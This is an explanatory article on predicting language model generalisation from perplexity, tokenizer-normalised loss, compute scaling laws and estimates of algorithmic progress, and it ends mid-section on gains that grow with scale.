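# Predicting language model generalisation from perplexity, compute and training data quality

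## Perplexity, training compute and generalisation: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that reads text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well those probabilities fit a real text, and a lower value means better prediction. It is easy to measure and requires no test questions or human markers. However, developers usually want to know how well the model will do on unfamiliar text, or on tasks such as answering medical questions and writing code.

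People use four quantities to try to estimate how well a language model will generalise: perplexity, training compute, the efficiency of the training methods, and the richness of the training data, meaning its quality, its diversity and how much structure a model can learn from it. The estimate usually proceeds in steps, from compute to perplexity, from perplexity on one text to perplexity on another, from there to accuracy on tasks, and finally from the raw model to the finished product. A step that holds for one group of models may fail for another.

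### Loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model then predicts the following token from the true text, even if it gave a higher probability to a different token.

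The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If "all" came next, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If "that" came next, it is 2.53. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the average over all N tokens of a text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the average loss is (ln 256) ÷ 4 = 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that perplexity is 1 if a model gives every true token a probability of 1, equals the vocabulary size if it guesses uniformly,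 and is infinite if it gives the true token a probability of zero.

Loss and perplexity carry the same information and always rank two models the same way on the same tokens. A drop of 0.1 nats in loss cuts perplexity by just under 10%, whatever the starting loss. A suitable code can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, measured in bits, so a model that predicts a text better also compresses it further.

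### Unpredictable text and model error

On ordinary text the loss cannot fall to zero, because the writer could have continued in more than one way. Suppose that after some phrase "the" and "a" each follow half the time. A perfect model gives both a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is still ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92. The first 0.69 is the entropy of the text, its own unpredictability. The remaining 0.22 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones and reaches zero only when the two agree. In general:

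loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy term is a property of the data alone. Training can therefore reduce only the other term.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so the entropy and the KL divergence cannot be calculated directly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) estimated them from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as models grow. The formula adds a constant, the irreducible loss, to a term that shrinks towards zero with more parameters or compute. The constant is an estimate of the entropy and the shrinking term an estimate of the KL divergence, on the assumption that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly. The method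 gave usable constants for small images, but for language even the largest models of 2020 did not allow a meaningful estimate.

Later measurements give an upper bound on the entropy of natural language, because a model's loss includes the model's own error. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a model loss of 2.56 nats per token, or roughly one bit per character at three to four characters per token. That agrees with the estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, from experiments in which people guessed the next letter. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models over long web documents and found that the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of a plateau, so the lower limit is still unknown.

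Entropy is the same for two models that read the same text with the same amount of context, so the difference between their total losses is purely a difference in model error. Comparing losses on two texts is much harder because their entropy may differ. Scheibner and colleagues found clearly higher losses on poetry than on Wikipedia, but could not tell whether poems are inherently less predictable or just further from the models' training data. Differences in the amount of context can also make the comparison misleading. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code in their benchmark, *Paloma*. They found high perplexity on the short posts of one social network and lower perplexity on long discussion threads from another forum, and attributed this mostly to the length of the documents.

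### Why perplexities from different tokenizers do not compare

Perplexity is an average per token, and tokenizers differ in how much text they put into each token. For example, two models could read the same million bytes of English, where a plain letter takes one byte, but split it into different numbers of tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 9.0 |
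| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Tokens in the text | about 222,000 | about 192,000 |
| Total loss (bits) | about 641,000 | about 610,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.64 | 0.61 |

By perplexity A wins comfortably. But B makes fewer predictions, each covering more text, and over the whole text its total loss is about 5% lower. B predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity. The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion for bits per byte:

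bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

For A this is 2.0 ÷ (4.5 × 0.693) = 0.64. Dividing by the number of words also works, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes evaluation software that reports both kinds of figure. All of these figures are slightly inaccurate. One sentence can correspond to several token sequences, but the tokenizer produces only one of them, and *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the probability the model gives to the others is left out.

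Plain perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences, according to *Objective vs. Search* (2026). This bias can be extreme in an unfamiliar script, where the tokenizer falls back on very small units, down to single bytes. The token count then rises, and, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) explains, perplexity is falsely low for a language the model has never learned.

Bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers, although it is commonly believed to be. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested this belief by scoring untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Under a neutral measure, these models would all score the same. On English web text with a standard type of tokenizer, a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers of equal vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits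 per byte, nearly thirty times the gap between A and B. The scores differ because a tokenizer is itself fitted to data. Common strings get their own tokens, so even uniform guessing over those tokens favours common text. Scores from untrained models don't show how much of this advantage remains after training, but B's lead reflects the model and its tokenizer together.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models, using 85 versions of one network that had read the same documents through different tokenizers. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on school mathematics problems (negative is the hoped-for direction, since lower bits per byte is better), and the correlation on a grammar test was +0.02. Scores varied across tokenizers by little more than they vary between repeated runs, which would weaken any correlation,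 and results from such similar models are weak evidence about models that differ a hundredfold in compute. But the grammar test had the least noise of the four and the weakest correlation, so noise probably isn't the only cause. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give all models the same vocabulary and use bits per byte only where that is impossible, which seems the right order of preference.

### Training compute, base models and post-training

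Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, using about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model. Some papers measure compute in petaflop-days, and each of these models took about ten.

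The six models were trained with nearly the same compute but on different text. The three trained only on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had worse perplexity across the benchmark than the three whose data also included more curated sources. Compute measures how much training took place, but not what the model was trained on or how good the methods were.

All of this concerns the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The systems people use have also gone through post-training, of which Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses, still by predicting tokens. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of answers where people have marked the better one, often by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desired outputs. Developers normally report how perplexity scales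 for base models, before post-training.

### Three senses of generalisation

Generalisation is performance on text or tasks that were not in the training data. The word covers three different achievements, and people often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest form of generalisation is predicting new text from the same source as the training data. Developers measure it by holding out a random portion of their corpus and calculating the loss on it. Most scaling laws describe this held-out loss.

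Text from a source other than the training data is harder to predict, and researchers call it out-of-distribution when it differs systematically from that data. One of the models in *Paloma* had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another. The second collection kept the papers' typesetting code, and the model had been trained only on filtered web pages, so it had seen almost no text like this. The unfamiliar format probably explains the gap better than any difference in the model's academic knowledge between the two collections.

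Downstream tasks require a model to give correct answers. Many can be written as text prediction. For example, to classify a film review, one can add "The sentiment of this sentence is" after it and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". MMLU, a benchmark with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, works in much the same way. The score on such tasks depends only on how the model ranks the options, while the loss depends on the probability of every token.

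### What perplexity as an indicator takes for granted

Anyone who reads a low perplexity as a sign of good generalisation makes six assumptions, usually without listing them.

1. The models tokenize text in comparable ways, or the measure corrects for the difference.
2. The test text did not leak into the training data.
3. The test text represents the target. A low loss on news articles is weak evidence about legal contracts or Python code.
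4. The average reflects the tokens that matter. If the probability of one decisive digit in a 1,000-token solution falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the average loss rises by 0.002 nats, and hardly anyone would notice.
5. The probabilities reflect what the model does when it generates. During measurement the model always continues the true text, but in use it continues its own output, mistakes included. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, point to earlier findings that searching for the most probable continuation gives worse text than a suitable kind of random sampling. They also warn that perplexity mixes confidence with correctness.
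6. No later training changes the ranking. The better base model must still be the better one after post-training.

Most of these are matters of degree, and experiments can test them. Leakage is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose 5% of the test text in the tokenizer example had been in A's training data, and A had memorised it so well that its loss there was zero. A's bits per byte would fall from 0.64 to 0.61, the same as B's, although A would be no better at predicting new text. Memorisation is rarely that complete, but gaps between competing models are often small, so even partial memorisation could affect a comparison.

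Developers who control their training data can search it for the test text. Magnusson and colleagues looked for exact copies of test paragraphs and removed every training document that contained one. They skipped paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols, which may match by coincidence, and did not check code, because its short lines recur in many documents. A search for exact copies also misses paraphrases and translations.

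Someone without access to the training data can use text too new to have been in it. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles in their collection for this reason. This guards well against leakage but somewhat weakens the third assumption, because recent news is full of names and events that no training text could contain, which may partly explain a higher loss on it.

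## How compute predicts perplexity

Perplexity falls so regularly with training compute that developers can forecast a large model's loss from much smaller ones. They train a range of small models, fit a scaling law to the final losses and extend the curve. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the usual form of the law, which they fitted to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

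L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

### The three terms

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can't capture every pattern in language. The third is the loss added by finite training, since the model was trained on only D tokens and its parameters were updated a limited number of times. Both terms follow power laws, so each doubling of N or D shrinks the matching term by a fixed percentage.

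Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters takes 21% off the second term and doubling the tokens takes 18% off the third. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token

That is a perplexity of just under 7. Most of the loss is irreducible, and two thirds of the remainder comes from limited data. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than Chinchilla's, although Gopher was four times the size and used about the same compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

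### From two variables to a law in compute

To predict loss from compute alone, one has to know how the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. Compute is roughly C = 6ND, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as many tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives two power laws in compute:

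N ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β)

D ∝ C^b, with b = α/(α + β)

Both penalties then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and they merge into a single term with one constant K:

L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

The published coefficients give γ = 0.154, so increasing compute tenfold removes about 30% of the reducible loss, the part above E. For a model at 1.94 nats, the loss falls by about 0.07 nats, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by less.

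The loss changes very little near the best split of compute between model size and training data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best model for a budget like Chinchilla's has about 40 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same budget has a loss less than 0.01 nats higher. This makes the loss easy to predict but the best model size hard to determine, because tiny errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimated best size.

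### Why the first two laws disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws to the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their power law for compute had an exponent of 0.050 and no irreducible term, so ten times the compute cut the whole loss by 11%. They knew the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

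Researchers disagreed about how to divide compute (C) between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues found N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, while Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponents give a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's increase both about 32 times. Large models of the time followed Kaplan's rule. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' results pointed to about 20.

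Hoffmann et al. estimated their exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute gave a = 0.50. Training models of different sizes on nine fixed compute budgets and finding the best size for each gave 0.49, and the fitted formula gave 0.46. They then trained two models on 10²¹ FLOP each, one close to the size Kaplan's law recommended (4.7 billion parameters) and one close to the size they recommended (2.8 billion). The smaller model reached the lower loss. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU and achieving lower bits per byte on every part of a large mixed collection of text. The smaller experiment is cleaner evidence, though, because Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), tokenizer and mix of data.

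Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one very long schedule for all models and estimated the results of shorter runs from losses partway through, while the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have if the rate had been lowered by the end.

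This explanation was reasonable but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two datasets, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They then made corrections one after another and measured the exponent *a* after each.

| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84–0.86 |
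| Compute of the output layer included | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed per adjustment. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This left out about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Their warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and some small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and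 the final set-up's exponent agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' without any decay. Even so, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes Kaplan's result to losses from early in training.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed Hoffmann's law was correct and simulated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen with small models and a parameter count that left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. The simulation produced an exponent close to Kaplan's. Both explanations attribute the discrepancy to choices that distort results for small models more than for large ones. This is particularly harmful in a scaling law because small models determine the slope of the line that researchers then extend.

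### The refit of Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann's law also had an error. Its formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the losses of 245 training runs from the colours of a published chart and repeated the fit, leaving out five runs with very few tokens per parameter. The new fit gave E = 1.82 instead of 1.69 and β = 0.37 instead of 0.28.

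Two mistakes explained the difference. The fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and D is so large that this inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explained the original's very narrow confidence interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. With the new coefficients, the formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

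The refit hardly changes predictions within the range of the data. The gap widens further out, as this comparison at 20 tokens per parameter shows (the original fit is without the rounding):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit (nats) | Refit (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 | 0.01 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.88 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

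Over a limited range, a loss that falls slowly towards a low floor follows nearly the same curve as one that falls quickly towards a higher floor. Distinguishing the two requires models with losses close to the floor, which take the most compute to train. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate this floor, the irreducible loss E, with a standard error of 0.03. But restoring the five runs they had excluded, 2% of the data, raises E by 0.07 nats to 1.89, so it is a weak estimate of the entropy of text. The best division of compute between parameters and training tokens is also uncertain, as their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP.

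### Over-training

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. But smaller models cost less to run, so developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, which researchers call over-training. Llama 2 7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, and its successor, Llama 3 8B, on about 1,900.

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Llama 3 8B, the refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.02 on Chinchilla's data. It predicts about 1.97 for Chinchilla itself, which used slightly less training compute. The smaller model's perplexity would be about 5% higher, but it takes roughly a ninth of the compute to run. The law still needed testing in this range, because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times more than any run used to fit it.

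Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, carried out such a test with 104 models. They rewrote the law in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N, on the assumption that α and β are equal:

L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η, with η = α/2

Here a and b are constants derived from A and B. M affects only the factor in brackets, so over-training should raise the reducible loss by a fixed proportion without changing how quickly it falls as compute grows. Models with different values of M formed parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes, as this predicts.

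Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small models. Four had between 11 and 411 million parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fifth had 11 million parameters and was trained on 320 tokens per parameter. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter), which took about 300 times as much compute as the five together. This prediction and another for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter were both within 0.7% of the actual loss.

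These errors look smaller than they are because they are percentages of the total loss. At 2 nats, an error of 0.7% is 0.014 nats, or almost a tenth of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refit. That is still a good result for a forecast across a 300-fold range of compute. The formula is less accurate for models trained on too little data. Models with five tokens per parameter did not fit the trend, and the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had even fewer tokens per parameter. Over-trained models can also be harder to fine-tune, which their pretraining loss doesn't show.

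### How small can the test models be?

Forecasts save the most money when they are based on tiny models, but many researchers had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the problem is poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million for validation, and reserved models with 268 million for the final test.

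The experiment varied the number of hyperparameter configurations tried for each model size. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models accurately only with 256.

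Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. A brief search therefore makes small models look worse than they are, by unpredictable amounts. Searching more thoroughly is feasible because small models take little compute to train. If tokens grow in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and a single run at one billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

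Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with Porian and colleagues' results because they estimated the best model size, whereas Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss, which is much less sensitive near the optimum. The effect of learning-rate decay also depended on what was being estimated. It barely changed Porian and colleagues' exponent, but it cut the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' predictions on the test models by 98%.

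Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted a law to each sample. The fits agreed well near the data, but their values for the irreducible loss differed widely, so the curves diverged at larger scales. Chance differences between samples were enough to cause this divergence, whereas a software fault had caused much of it in Hoffmann's case.

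The way a scaling law treats irreducible loss can change which model design it favours. Lourie and colleagues compared a transformer that rescales the network's internal values before each processing step (pre-norm) with one that does so afterwards (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they trained. Fitting a separate irreducible loss for each design predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm far beyond the tested range, while fitting one shared value kept pre-norm ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and they recommend comparing scaling laws close to the data. That seems right, since nobody could measure the irreducible loss well enough to settle the question by extrapolation.

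A different formula may improve predictions somewhat. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Hoffmann form with a modified law on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the Hoffmann form's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The modified law nearly halved the error inside the range. Far outside the range, it was much better when fitted to one selection of the runs, but barely better when fitted to all of them.

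### A separate law for each recipe

The constants in a scaling law depend on the data, tokenizer, network design and training method of the models used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues note that the scale constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. A loss of 1.94 from Hoffmann's formula is a prediction for Chinchilla's tokenizer and mixture of text, and we can infer little from it about a model trained on other material.

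The rule for dividing compute carries over better. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on filtered web pages and on program code and found exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the rule still depends somewhat on the data, citing work by the company DeepSeek in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight curve in what should have been a straight line, which suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than their law predicts. Their training runs used less than one full pass over the data, so the law doesn't cover cases where developers run out of new text and have to repeat it.

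A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed, tunes the small models thoroughly and extrapolates to a few hundred times the compute can expect to predict the loss to within about 1%. This is the loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data, the weakest of the three senses of generalisation. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text fell roughly in parallel, and models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar abilities. But these are empirical findings that the scaling law does not guarantee.

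## Algorithmic efficiency: counting better methods as extra compute

A scaling law describes one training recipe, but developers keep changing their recipes. Researchers often account for this by counting better methods as extra compute. If a new method reaches a given loss with half the compute, they treat it as if compute had doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over the methods of a reference year.

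The gain from better methods is the compute that the old methods need to reach a target loss, divided by the compute that the new methods need. Suppose a certain loss takes 10²² FLOP to reach with the methods of January 2020, and the required compute halves every 8 months. By January 2022 it has halved three times, to 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is 2³ = 8. A developer who still uses 10²² FLOP in January 2022 has an effective compute of 8 × 10²² FLOP in 2020 terms. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, this eightfold increase removes about 27% of the reducible loss.

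Hernandez and Brown popularised the method with image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. They also warned that this could greatly understate progress. AlexNet's accuracy was achievable in 2012, but the methods of that year might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a much harder target, which would make the calculated gain enormous too. The measured gain therefore depends on the target as well as on the two methods.

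### A rate of progress from published perplexities

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of progress mostly from perplexities that other researchers had already published, which avoided the expense of retraining hundreds of old models. They collected results for more than 400 models on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. About 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, all of which the analysis needed. The main analysis used at most three models per paper.

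They started from Hoffmann's law and replaced the parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since the reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the required compute halves every ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D) years. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it from their data, and report that including it made little difference to the halving time. They compared about 90 versions of the model by repeatedly leaving out one data point and predicting it from the others. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test set, but the same exponents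 and rates of progress for all three.

The central estimates are g_N = 0.06 and g_D = 0.90, which imply a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure, a median over many resamplings of the data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to a gain of about 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The two rates are much less certain than their sum, and neither differs significantly from zero. In resamplings where one rate was higher, the other tended to be lower.

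Differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they acknowledge that no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

The effect on a short forecast of loss is much smaller, because loss falls slowly with compute. Over two years, the interval covers gains from 3× to 40×. Under Hoffmann's exponent, a model with 0.25 nats of reducible loss would improve by 0.04 to 0.11 nats. That range is still several times the error of a good forecast within a single recipe.

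### Weaknesses in the data

Perplexities from different tokenizers are not comparable, and this dataset mixes them. Ho and colleagues tested the effect by adding a term for vocabulary size, which changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.0 months. Most models tested on the same collection had similar vocabularies, so differences between tokenizers are probably not a serious problem here.

Differences in test procedure are harder to dismiss. A year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which Ho and colleagues consider too much for changes in procedure to explain. However, later models generally use more context for each prediction, which also lowers perplexity. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this could account for a yearly fall in loss 10–60% as large as the one they attribute to better methods. Some of that fall is real progress, since developers had to find ways of handling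 longer texts, but it isn't a gain in efficiency at a fixed context length.

Newer models are usually larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of date and compute. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this assumption "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower.

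### Estimates from benchmark scores

Later estimates replaced perplexity with scores on tasks. A single benchmark can't cover many years, because early models all fail it and later ones all get nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

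Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. The scale sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. A single number can't represent every skill. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images.

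Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress by assuming that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation shared the same data and algorithms. The estimates of k averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

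The result depends heavily on k. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. The first two Llama generations gave gains of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, with a lower k, gave 20×. The paper leaves this difference unexplained, and its full range is 1× to 50×. Four models per generation are too few to estimate k well.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher figure. It measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. Scher divided a published index that averages ten benchmarks into levels. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had set new records for reaching it with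 the least compute. The median gain across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

The individual lines ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Some cover only a few months and a handful of models, so a single efficient release can produce an enormous annual rate. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute, which works out at 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suggested that two models with unusually high compute were driving the results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better summary.

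Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual estimates omit the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which a comparison of training compute omits. A rate of 16× may be a reasonable estimate of how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability, but it would be a poor guide to the next frontier model's perplexity.

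### Gains that grow with scale

The estimates so far treat a gain as the same multiplier at every level of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They removed innovations from a modern transformer one at a time and found that most had each saved less than half the compute. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. The combined gain was 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

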